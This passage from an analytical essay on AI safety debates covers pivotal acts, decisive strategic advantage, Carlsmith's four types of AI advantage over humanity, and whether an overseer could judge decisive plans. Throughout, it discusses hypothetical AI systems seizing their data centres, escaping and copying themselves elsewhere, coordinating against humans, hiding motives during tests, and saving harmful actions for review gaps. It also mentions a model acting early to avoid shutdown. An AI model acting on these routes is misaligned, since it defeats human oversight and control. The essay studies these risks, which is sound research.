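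A process is also easier to oversee. If countries install the system one at a time, people can see how the first installation works before they approve the second, while a unilateral act has to work everywhere at once.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning all the world's AI chips only because Critch left it vague. Critch didn't say who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, or what would happen to a country that refused. Yudkowsky said he had chosen the chip-burning example to be frank about how scary such plans are. His complaint about the immune system is fair, since a network that can switch off any computer on Earth is a weapon no matter how many countries install it. But it doesn't answer Critch's points about hiring, fear and racing.

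John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, answered those arguments by comparing the chances of success. Governments haven't banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even though everyone understands plagues and no giant industry profits from the work. He saw no reason to think demonstrations of AI would move governments to do something much harder. He thought aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by multiple orders of magnitude, even allowing for how other people react to the plan. This is a very strong claim, because it means that if a unilateral plan had a 10% chance of working, an international one would have at most a 0.1% chance.

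Another commenter doubted that the unilateral route is easier, arguing that every government would treat a group that destroyed the world's AI hardware as an enemy. The group would have to defend itself against all of them and stop them from rebuilding, which would more or less require it to become the world government. An AI system that could do this safely might be no easier to build than one that is safe in general, even though a pivotal act was supposed to require less. Wentworth suggested that AI-driven propaganda might avoid antagonising governments, though he didn't present this as a realistic plan.

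Refusing to act can also be dangerous. One defender of pivotal acts cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which held up COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. This lowered the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests caused far more harm. An overseer could make the same mistake by rejecting every risky plan to prevent an AI catastrophe. To judge such plans correctly, as solved oversight requires, the overseer has to consider what will happen if nobody acts.

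### Drawing a line through a continuum

Some critics would drop the concept altogether. One says that it introduces an artificial break in a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of protection in many places so that failures don't spread, not through one decisive intervention. Heroic firefighters might save the plant in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from elsewhere. On this view, AI could become safe in a similar way, through gradual pressures such as customers preferring systems that do what they ask, without any event that anyone would recognise as decisive.

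Defenders of pivotal acts reply that there is no smooth path from the present to a good outcome, so someone has to do something deliberate and large. They don't think it matters that history has few pivotal acts, because AGI would be new. They also value the concept because it forces people to be concrete about whether a plan would end the danger. They argue that many plans sound helpful but wouldn't end it, even if people carried out all of them together.

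The critics are clearly right that the line is arbitrary. Going from 10% to 90% counts and going from 50% to 51% doesn't, but it's unclear whether going from 40% to 60% does. An overseer doesn't need to settle this, because what matters for oversight is how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether anyone could correct it afterwards, and both are matters of degree. The limit ρ in Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting already measures the harm on a continuous scale.

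The line matters more when asking which AI systems are dangerous. Yudkowsky claims that no system weak enough to be safe by default could perform a pivotal act. If usefulness and danger both increase gradually, there may be a middle range of systems that are somewhat useful and only somewhat dangerous, which dividing systems into weak and strong would hide.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Unlike a pivotal act, a decisive strategic advantage is a position rather than an action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could be an AI system, a company or a state.

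In an online reading group run by Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one participant suggested the United States just after the Second World War, when no other country had atomic bombs, as a historical example of decisive strategic advantage. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might well have survived the loss of a few cities. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do so. The United States never tried. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the likely number of deaths, and Soviet bombers and missiles later ended the opportunity.

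Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale thinks willingness should count, and redefines the advantage as the ability and plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. By this definition, the members of an enforceable international AI treaty could hold the advantage jointly, without using force. Pimpale's definition makes sense for democracies, because the limits on what they would be willing to do are fairly well known. Bostrom's is more useful for AI systems, because nobody can yet reliably predict what an AI system would be willing to do.

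What counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. An AI system that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. For this reason Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a major strategic advantage, which only has to be large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

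In the reading group, Christiano thought a decisive advantage would require a very fast change, probably one that took most people by surprise. In his example, a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. But a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if the one thing it owned, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more valuable than everything else.

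People still disagree about whether advanced AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects advanced AI to produce new weapons and a lead that its holder could keep indefinitely. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an AI system that could overpower today's AI might not overpower rivals who are only slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

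### Carlsmith's four types

Several AI systems could together have a decisive advantage over humanity even if none had one alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term for the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try, and he distinguishes four types.

With a unilateral advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith counts copies of a system as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same results in the world, so a million copies of one model across a thousand data centres could be a single agent. He thinks people should try to avoid ever giving an AI system this advantage, and plausibly can, by spreading power widely and improving defences so that the rest of the world can still resist any one agent.

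A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over by working together and are able to work together. Suppose a country relies on one AI system to stop hackers, another to check what the first is doing, and others to run its defences against foreign armies. Each keeps the others in check, but if they all cooperated, nothing would be left to stop them. This kind of advantage is harder to avoid, because the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI agent is to use other powerful AI agents. People could rely more on ordinary software and on AI systems that aren't agents, or deny the agents private channels for making plans. Carlsmith still thinks some set of agents will probably get this advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated.

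AI agents have a short-term correlation advantage if humans would lose control when enough of them sought power within a short period, each for its own reasons and without cooperating. This would be unlikely to happen by chance, but a war or natural disaster could improve many agents' chances of success at once. One agent's attempt could also prompt others to join in, or to take what they can before people tighten security. Carlsmith considers this advantage even harder to avoid, because cutting off communication between the agents isn't enough to prevent it.

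With a long-term correlation advantage, the separate attempts can be spread over a long period. One agent might escape from a company and copy itself onto servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later without knowing about the first. This kind of advantage is easier to avoid than the short-term kind because people have six months to deal with the first escape before the second, although the agents need even less luck with their timing.

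Solved oversight would block any of these attempts that an agent had to submit for approval, but agents could still be in a position to succeed.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that people must make advanced AI safe on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. Carlsmith ties this to the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people can be safe because a takeover attempt would fail, but afterwards their safety depends on the systems choosing not to attempt one.

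People might not notice when AI systems become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and there may be no exact moment when this happens. One system might have a 1% chance of succeeding if it tried, its successor 20% and the next one 70%. Even if people got the first critical try right, they would face another with every more powerful system.

Carlsmith thinks the phrase can mislead. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, and the drinker can't learn from failure. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. Being unable to learn from a fatal mistake is alarming only if the mistake is reasonably likely. People can also learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI system in an unsuccessful attempt to take over.

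People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising where mistakes do less harm. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back.

Testing an AI system differs from rehearsing a Moon landing because the system might behave well in tests when it can tell that a takeover would fail, and then behave differently once it could succeed. Much of Carlsmith's worry is about whether people can learn enough about a system's motives in low-stakes situations, particularly if the system is trying to stop them. The claim that a system might hide its motives is separate from the claim that the first try has to go right, and it needs its own evidence.

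Solving oversight would remove part of the problem, because the overseer would correctly judge even the first decisive plan. The critical test would then be whether the system submits its plan the first time it could succeed without approval.

To act without asking permission, a system may first need to seize control, for example by taking over the servers it runs on. This is comparatively easy, and it takes a resource from people and ends their ability to see what the system is doing or stop it. It is not a pivotal act, and it most likely would not give the system a decisive strategic advantage, though the system could use the servers to work towards one.

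| | Difficulty | Reversibility | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of control | Comparatively low; one badly protected resource may be enough | People may recover the resource, but only by means the system doesn't control | The system, or whoever directs it |
| Pivotal act | Very high; it has to change humanity's long-run prospects | It has to last, or at least last until people have used the time it buys | Humanity, if it works; perhaps also whoever carries it out |
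| Decisive strategic advantage | Very high against strong, alert rivals; lower if a sudden change surprises them | Rivals may catch up if the holder doesn't use it; domination could be permanent if it does | The holder, which may be an AI system, a group of them, a company or a state |

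## The argument that overseen pivotal actions carry little of the risk

Shlegeris and Habryka disagreed in 2022 about whether a seizure of control or a pivotal action is the greater danger to people who have a reliable overseer. Shlegeris thought the typical catastrophic action is a fairly easy seizure of control, such as an AI system taking over the computers it runs on.

The system can build up power gradually if nobody notices that anything is wrong, so it doesn't have to be able to take over the world at that moment. Eventually it would need enough power to defend its computers and overcome human opposition. It wouldn't need to be much smarter than people, however. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against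 us.

Shlegeris assumes that developers have an expensive but accurate way to check whether a proposed action is catastrophic. They still have to make sure the system never does anything the check would reject. He said people are sometimes confused about why developers wouldn't just ask a system that could take over the world in a single action for a few extremely powerful actions that would save the world, and check those. He answered that he wasn't assuming the system is that powerful. People could lose a lot of control through a few small changes, long before any system could save the world in a few steps.

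Habryka first objected that the example was too narrow, since a system might get computing power elsewhere or get people to provide it. Shlegeris accepted almost all of these alternatives. His point was that in all of them the system takes control away from people instead of directly performing a pivotal act.

Habryka agreed that this distinction matters but didn't want to call the easier action typical. He argued that even if people prevent seizures of control, AI systems will keep getting smarter, and a much smarter one could kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. Preventing seizures of control is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and he thought the later problem of much smarter systems was the hard one.

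Shlegeris replied that he was asking what risk remains once people have solved scalable oversight. If a system can do something pivotal in a single action, and people haven't already lost control, they can have the overseer check what it proposes. They only need to check a few actions before the system has saved the world. So he stood by his claim that pivotal acts account for little of the existential risk from catastrophic actions, in the technical sense of "catastrophic".

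Habryka and Shlegeris seem to have been assuming different things. Habryka supposed that people had solved the problem of seizures, which they might do with excellent computer security that wouldn't help anyone judge a plan to rebuild the world's industry. The later disaster could then happen as soon as someone built a smart enough system. Shlegeris supposed that people had an overseer who could judge any plan, so the disaster could happen only if a system got around the overseer.

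Shlegeris later wished he had given two typical examples, a system taking control of its data centre and a system escaping from it. A year after the exchange, he still mostly stood by his point and thought the two were about equally likely. Including escape makes recovery look harder, because an escaped system may be harder to find than one in a known data centre.

### Zero-sum and positive-sum actions

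Shlegeris also called the typical catastrophic action zero-sum. Stealing a computer, for example, only changes who has it, whereas a positive-sum action such as building a computer creates something new.

Habryka called the killing of nearly everyone "positive-sum", in quotation marks. The label sounds strange for that result and makes more sense for the new technology behind it. One reader read the contrast as one between an AI system that reassigns the Earth's existing capabilities to itself and one that greatly increases the total. In game theory, "zero-sum" means that the players' gains and losses cancel out exactly. Shlegeris didn't mean the term in that sense, and people could lose far more from a seizure than the system gains.

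Another objection was that an AI system might buy computing power from a willing seller, and both sides of a sale usually benefit. Shlegeris answered that whether the purchase is zero-sum depends on whose money the system spends. If its creators gave it the money, the resources come from them, so he counts the purchase as zero-sum. If the system sold a ten-trillion-dollar invention of its own and spent the proceeds on computers, that would be less zero-sum. He expected the first kind of purchase to happen before the second.

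Positive-sum actions are probably also harder for an overseer to judge than zero-sum ones, even if zero-sum ones come earlier and are easier to carry out. Suppose an AI system that helps to run the air programme asks for sole authority to sign software updates. Granting the request wouldn't clean any more air, so the company could ban all such requests without losing much. But rejecting the plan to clean the air in a billion buildings means more epidemics. The overseer has to weigh the lives lost in those epidemics against the plan's risks, and no simple rule can settle that.

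### The five premises

Shlegeris gave his argument in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The overseer correctly judges every action that someone submits to it.
2. People still hold control when the system proposes a decisive action.
3. A system that is able to act decisively needs only a few actions to do so.
4. The same power can end the danger from unsafe AI.
5. The operators would use it for that purpose.

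The conclusion is that, once people have solved oversight, little of the risk lies in pivotal actions themselves.

The first two premises are enough to show that no bad pivotal action goes ahead, as long as control means that the system can't act without approval. But people who only block bad actions still live with powerful AI systems, and something could go wrong later. The other three premises are meant to show that the period in which this could happen would be short.

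Shlegeris's conclusion is about the share of the risk that comes from pivotal actions, not the total risk. It would hold even if the chance of a catastrophe were 40%, with 39 percentage points from seizures of control and 1 from pivotal actions.

Premise 1 is part of what solved oversight means, but a real overseer might not satisfy it. Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that one could. If the overseer sometimes approves bad plans, the conclusion fails, because approving just one could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If the overseer's only mistakes are rejecting good plans, the conclusion still holds, but ending the danger takes longer.

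### Whether people still hold control

Shlegeris's reply to Habryka covers only the case where people haven't already lost control. He doesn't claim that they will keep it, and his main point was that losing it is the typical catastrophe.

A system might try to seize control well before it could be confident of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system that wants to survive and expects its developers to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. The system might also overestimate its chances, or have a goal that doesn't require taking over the world. The piece cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a model that knows its developers will replace it in a few months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success.

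People might also give control away. One commenter thought a system might be more likely to get unauthorised access through an insider than on its own. Habryka expected an even simpler failure, in which a reckless team has already put the system in charge of its own computers and training.

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), also suggests that the danger comes early. He thinks that by the time any AI system can decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have radically advanced human research. In the first case, the catastrophe happens before anyone proposes a decisive action, and in the second, people have much better tools for dealing with such an action.

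He expects this order of events because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive work, which selects against systems that hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to strike. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) replies that this depends on how developers build the system, since one trained in a field with plenty of data and then used in a field with little might fail on purpose in the second. So training makes hidden abilities less likely but doesn't rule them out.

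If people do lose control first, nobody submits the decisive action to the overseer. Suppose a system takes over its data centre in March and kills most of humanity in November. Shlegeris would count the March takeover as the catastrophic action, since preventing it would have prevented everything that followed. His conclusion still holds in this sense, and it's a good reason to work on preventing such takeovers. But solving oversight would not save anyone in this case, because the system never asks for approval.

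A failed attempt could help people if they noticed it. One commenter suggested preparing a "Giant Alarm" to alert sceptical experts that a catastrophe had almost happened. This works only while systems make attempts that people can detect and stop.

### A few actions or millions

If a decisive project takes five actions, the overseer could spend a month on each. But large projects usually involve an enormous number of decisions, and Shlegeris wondered whether he should have said "episodes" instead of "actions". An episode could contain any number of steps, so even with few episodes to judge, the overseer might have to read a very long record for each.

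Suppose the project takes five million steps, and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 420 people working full-time for a year. If a careless rival will have an equally powerful system in six months, the project needs about 830 reviewers to finish first. A large company or a government could employ that many. But if each step takes a week to review, the work would take about 100,000 person-years. Even if oversight is solved, in the sense that people can practically review five steps, reviewing five million may be impractical.

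If AI develops as Christiano expects, the larger number is more plausible. He expects early transformative AI systems to carry out impressive technological projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large collaborations. Many people would take part at first, and AI systems would do more of the work over time. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can train a system safely on easy tasks and then rely on it for a decisive one. He says they also couldn't practise the decisive task itself. If the task were destroying the world's AI chips, for example, other people would notice before the developers had made a thousand failed attempts.

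If Christiano is right, people can check much of the work in small pieces. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* questions whether this is true of a project as ambitious as defending the world against unsafe AI. A reader can check a formal proof one line at a time, and the proof is valid if every line follows. But general reasoning involves running experiments, building models to explain the results and relying on those models. To follow a complicated argument of this kind, a reader may have to learn a new way of describing the problem, which they can't do from a small piece of the argument.

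Assuming that the overseer's verdicts are always right removes this difficulty, because judging a small step correctly requires considering the whole project. But then the estimate of ten minutes per step is far too low, since a reviewer would first need to understand what the step is for.

A long project also gives the system more opportunities to act without approval. Suppose one step in a million goes ahead unreviewed because of a gap in the approval process. This would almost certainly not happen in five actions, but it would happen five times on average in five million steps. If the gaps were random, most unreviewed steps would be harmless, but a system trying to avoid review could save its most harmful action for a gap.

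Even if the project takes millions of steps, the overseer still blocks every bad step it sees, so pivotal actions remain a small source of risk. But people could no longer expect the system to save the world after a few checks. They would have to keep control of a very powerful system for months or years. The total risk would probably be larger, and seizures of control would probably make up an even larger share of it.

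### Whether a safe system could be strong enough

Habryka said it seems hard to stop further AI development without a system that could also kill nearly everyone. Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in 2022, writing that people have failed to name a "pivotal weak act" because none exists. An act is weak in this sense if a passively safe system could perform it, meaning a system too weak to do serious damage even if it tried. *AGI Ruin* makes the same claim about "pivotal weak uses". It is a later version of his list of dangers, released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

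His argument goes roughly like this. Other developers are about as capable as you are, and they don't want you to stop them. If human abilities were enough to stop them, you could do it today without advanced AI. So you need a system that can do things you couldn't work out how to do yourself. A system that can overcome all their resistance is strong enough to be very dangerous if it has the wrong aims.

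He adds that useful abilities bring dangerous ones with them. His example is that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue cars, because whatever it learns about driving one also works for the other. He compares a system carrying out a pivotal action to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only as long as its designers' safeguards keep working. A sponge is safe without safeguards, but building one doesn't stop anyone else from destroying the world six months later.

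In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes the claim with approval and treats the danger as a reason why no single actor should attempt such an act.

Others were less sure. One commenter pointed out that it's hard to prove a negative, and asked why the answer couldn't be something as ordinary as talking to the people who run the leading AI companies. Another replied that there are too many companies and countries, that it would be hard to check whether anyone was cheating, and that investors could fund new developers.

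A task that people can't do today also doesn't necessarily require a system with abilities people lack. Some tasks are beyond people only because they take too much work. Suppose 50,000 engineers could fix the security flaws in the world's most important software in ten years. Nobody will hire them, but AI systems with ordinary engineering skills might do the same work in months. Christiano expects AI systems to transform the world by being fast and cheap well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of it.

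This doesn't give us a pivotal weak act, though, because a million fast copies of a moderately skilled engineer aren't weak. If Cold Takes is right, they could threaten humanity without being any smarter than people. The example does suggest that a helpful system could be dangerous because of how many copies are running, which people can limit more easily than what a single system understands.

Someone else hoped for a system that was superhuman at one kind of engineering but no better than people at other dangerous tasks. Another person shared this hope but thought developers would need to monitor the system's internal workings and steer what it learned. That may be possible, but the system would then be safe because its developers shaped it carefully, whereas a weak act requires a system that is safe without such work.

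Shlegeris never assumed that a system able to stop further AI development would be weak, so Yudkowsky and Habryka don't refute him even if they are right that any such system could also kill nearly everyone. If people have a perfect overseer and are still in control, they can ask a dangerous system for help and reject any harmful plan. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* itself says that the builders of a safe system would have to run it where it could kill everybody.

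Premise 4 depends on the reverse claim, that any system able to kill nearly everyone could also stop the danger from unsafe AI. Neither Yudkowsky nor Habryka has to accept that, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

### The power to destroy and the power to protect

Nuclear weapons could kill a large part of humanity, but no country that has them can reliably shoot down everyone else's. One commenter noted that the defence against this kind of technology has so far mostly consisted of convincing people not to use it. Similarly, an AI system might be able to cause an enormous disaster but unable to stop another developer from building an unsafe system.

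Protecting the world is harder than destroying it because the protector has to find every dangerous project, stop it, keep people from starting it again and, unlike a destroyer, leave the rest of society in working order. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* attributes to Yudkowsky the comparison that if a rocket's designers overlook something important, the mistake is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it use less fuel. Similarly, an unexpected effect is more likely to spoil a plan to save the world than a plan to wreck it.

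The protection also has to survive attack. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one reader argued that a network for detecting rogue AI would need to process data from an enormous number of computers with complicated, regularly updated software, so a capable enough attacker could probably hack it. Another reader had pointed out that engineers can make simple, specialised systems very hard to attack, for example with unchangeable code and several computers that check each other. But such a system might be too limited to recognise a new kind of rogue AI.

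So there could be years when some AI systems can kill nearly everyone but none can end the danger. An overseer could then correctly reject every catastrophic plan without making the world safer from systems that had no overseer. Shlegeris's conclusion would still hold for overseen systems, but only as long as people kept control of them, and a few good decisions would no longer be enough.

Christiano rejects the assumption that one act has to end the danger. He says aligned AI systems could reduce it gradually by advancing AI safety research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned system might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already fixed the obvious security flaws and taken the most profitable online work, an unaligned system will have fewer computers to break into and fewer ways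 to earn money.

Yudkowsky objects that plans like these don't stop the next developer. If another company can destroy the world six months later, the first company's useful research doesn't help much. Christiano could answer that six months of much faster safety research might help the next company too. He expects that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

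*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* questions whether safety research would speed up along with research on making AI more powerful. It may be much easier to specify a goal for AI research, such as a higher score on a test, than what counts as progress on alignment. Developers would then have better training data for making AI more powerful than for making it safe. This is a serious problem today, but solving oversight would remove much of it, because developers would have a correct verdict on each piece of safety research to use for training.

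For this reason, Christiano's approach looks stronger under solved oversight than it does today. If it works, people don't need a system that can end the danger in one act, and Shlegeris's conclusion still holds without premise 4. It would take longer than the rescue Shlegeris described, so people would have to keep control for longer. The same review prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because it leaves the form of protection open while making clear that the aligned AI must be capable enough to provide it.

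### Whether the operators would use it

Even if a system can end the danger and the overseer approves its plan, somebody has to tell it to go ahead. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that anyone would. He says all known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public will seriously consider, and he expects them to stay there. A company that wanted to obey the law and keep its customers would probably not authorize such a plan.

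Christiano thinks the operators would also face strong resistance. A company with enough hard power to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could use that power to dictate a new world order. Governments would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence, whatever the company said about its intentions. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how effectively they would respond. Critch adds that merely planning a pivotal action makes rivals more afraid and more reckless.

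Even if oversight were solved, the outcome would still depend on what the operators want. The overseer judges the plans that someone puts to it, but nobody has to ask for the plan that would save the world. The operators might use the system to make money, or approve something harmful because it benefits them. They might also decide that the whole approach is too dangerous. In a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky advises humanity to "back off and augment", meaning to increase human intelligence before trying to build advanced AI. That may be wise, but it takes time, and other developers would have to stop as well.

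MIRI's *AGI Ruin* says that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. This is a guess, but it shows why it matters if the leading actor does nothing. If each of the five independently has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 23%, even if the leading actor's overseer never makes a mistake. The leading actor's system would take no pivotal actions in this case, so Shlegeris would still be right that its pivotal actions contribute little to the risk.

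## Whether an overseer could judge a decisive plan

Shlegeris starts his argument by assuming an overseer who correctly judges every action, including a plan to change the world in a few steps. Nobody has such an overseer, and people disagree about whether one is possible. Yudkowsky thinks people can't check a plan powerful enough to end the danger from unsafe AI. Christiano thinks checking a plan is usually much easier than producing it.

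### Checking and producing

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't use their own knowledge to work out everything a plan for a pivotal act would do. He claims that a pivotal act requires a system that can work out things people can't. Its plan must therefore rely on something people haven't worked out, even if that is only the fact that this series of actions leads to the result they want.

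He doesn't think it would help to show them the complete design. His example is someone from the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design is correct, they won't understand why the air comes out cold, because the cooling relies on laws of physics they don't know. He thinks people are in a similar position with the human mind, which they understand very poorly.

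The system might also be trying to mislead its overseers. Yudkowsky points out that people can't be sure of seeing through the plans of someone equally clever who wants to fool them, let alone something cleverer. Reading how the system arrived at its plan might expose the deception, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says the claim that people couldn't check such plans is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that it doesn't fit practical experience of research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. In the discussion of his post, one defender of his view said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they would never have had, and that testing whether someone has built a working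 quantum computer is much easier than building one.

The AI alignment researcher Jan Leike gives another example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but if an AI model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, they can easily confirm the bug. This method is better for showing that a program is bad than that it is good, because a model that reports no bugs may have missed one or withheld it. That limits its use for approving a decisive plan, which requires knowing that the plan is good.

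Christiano also doubts that AI systems will know so many things that people don't. He thinks they may well build up most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and experiments, much as people do. In that case, people could read the papers and repeat the experiments. The visitor from the thirteenth century might understand the air conditioner after a few months of lessons about gases, if the teacher was honest and the decision could wait that long.

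John Wentworth thinks this question explains most of his disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that if he came to believe that checking solutions is generally easy, his other views about AI would mostly come to resemble Christiano's. (Christiano himself says that the ease of checking isn't central to his hopes for AI safety.)

Critics of Christiano's claim argue that in many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask. Someone who pays for an app can see that it runs, but may not think to ask whether it has security holes or whether the next programmer will understand the code. To ask the right questions about a new kind of technology, an overseer may need much of the expertise it took to invent it.

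Most examples of easy checking also involve people who were trying to get things right, and even their errors can go unnoticed for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, which Kempe had not tried to hide.

Review is much less reliable when a plan's author is looking for a way past the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves only one in a million bad plans. That would be excellent if the plans came from honest engineers, but a system that could produce a hundred million bad plans and predict the reviewer's reaction to each could choose from about a hundred that would pass. The reviewer therefore has to be more reliable when the system is better at searching.

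The overseer has one big advantage: they can reject any plan they don't understand. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will stop running, but programmers routinely write programs that obviously do. Similarly, an overseer can demand a plan that is easy to check. Yudkowsky would answer that no plan is both easy to check and powerful enough to end the danger. Christiano's argument from ordinary research doesn't refute this, because ordinary research doesn't include plans that powerful.

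An overseer needs to know only that a plan's bad effects will stay within acceptable limits, so Yudkowsky sets the standard too high when he asks for an understanding of all its effects. Engineers can be confident that a bridge won't fall down without knowing all of its effects.

### What people can learn before, during and after a trial

How much an overseer can find out in advance depends a lot on what the AI system has produced. A decisive plan might include any of these:

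| Output | What people can check before use | What only a trial shows | What may take years to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally verified proof | Whether every step follows, and whether the theorem means what they think it means | Whether the real world fits the theorem's assumptions | A mistake in the statement of the theorem that everyone overlooked |
| Chip design | Whether the circuit meets its specification in simulations and, for some parts, by proof | Manufacturing faults, heat and real speed | Wear, and security holes that nobody knew to look for |
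| Medicine | What it contains, and what it does to cells and animals | Whether it works in people, and its common side effects | Rare side effects, and slow ones such as cancer |
| Air programme | How the devices perform in a test chamber, what the contracts allow, and who can send updates | How the devices perform in real buildings | The effects of breathing treated air for decades, and of doing so everywhere |

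People can check a formal proof more thoroughly than anything else in the table. The proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a fairly small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones, no matter how clever or dishonest the author was.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hasn't made public. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and an article in The Next Web, many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, readers only have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. For the others, a mathematician has to follow the whole argument. If that takes a month per manuscript, checking a hundred would take one mathematician about eight years.

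Reading the statement can be hard too, particularly when it's about software. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that when people can no longer judge every change to a program, they should instead judge the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy. These are short, rarely change, and are far fewer than the changes. Machines can check each change against them. This seems right for a requirement like "no update may change who can sign updates", but it works less well for "the devices must not harm anyone", because nobody can write down everything that harm involves.

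A product can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous. In 2018, researchers disclosed security flaws in computer chips, called Spectre and Meltdown, that allowed a program to learn secrets by measuring small differences in timing. Intel had been selling affected chips for about two decades. The chips computed the right answers, and the engineers who checked them hadn't considered that timing could reveal a password.

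Even a careful drug trial can end too early to reveal a harm. From the 1940s, doctors gave the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers linked the drug to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. A trial would have found this only if someone had suspected a risk to the children and followed them into their teens and twenties.

The air company could try its devices in 1,000 buildings, each used by 100 people. If the treated air seriously harmed one person in 100,000, the trial would produce about one case, which doctors would probably attribute to something else. If eight billion people breathed the air, there would be about 80,000 cases. Some effects might not occur in a trial. If people everywhere stopped catching colds, their immunity to related viruses might weaken, but people in a trial would still catch colds outside the treated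 buildings.

So the company would expand in stages, from a thousand buildings to a million, and stop if something went wrong. Many decisive plans, such as disabling the world's AI hardware, can't be carried out this way. Christiano's examples come from fields where people can test things and try again, but the overseer of an all-at-once plan has only the evidence available before the plan is carried out.

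### How debate is meant to help

An overseer could use a debate between two AI systems to help check a plan. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function will return the wrong value. The first goes through the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can settle the debate by looking up which version the program uses, without understanding the rest of the change.

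In this kind of debate, called recursive debate, the debaters keep breaking a disputed claim into smaller ones. Examining every argument and every reply would take far too long, so they follow only one path. If both debaters are good, they will choose the path that matters most, and the winner should therefore be the one who would also have won a complete examination.

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it's really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater then divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

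At least one of those claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for numbers this large. If the opponent guesses an interval, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ones. The opponent loses because they can't say where the argument is wrong, even though they know that it is.

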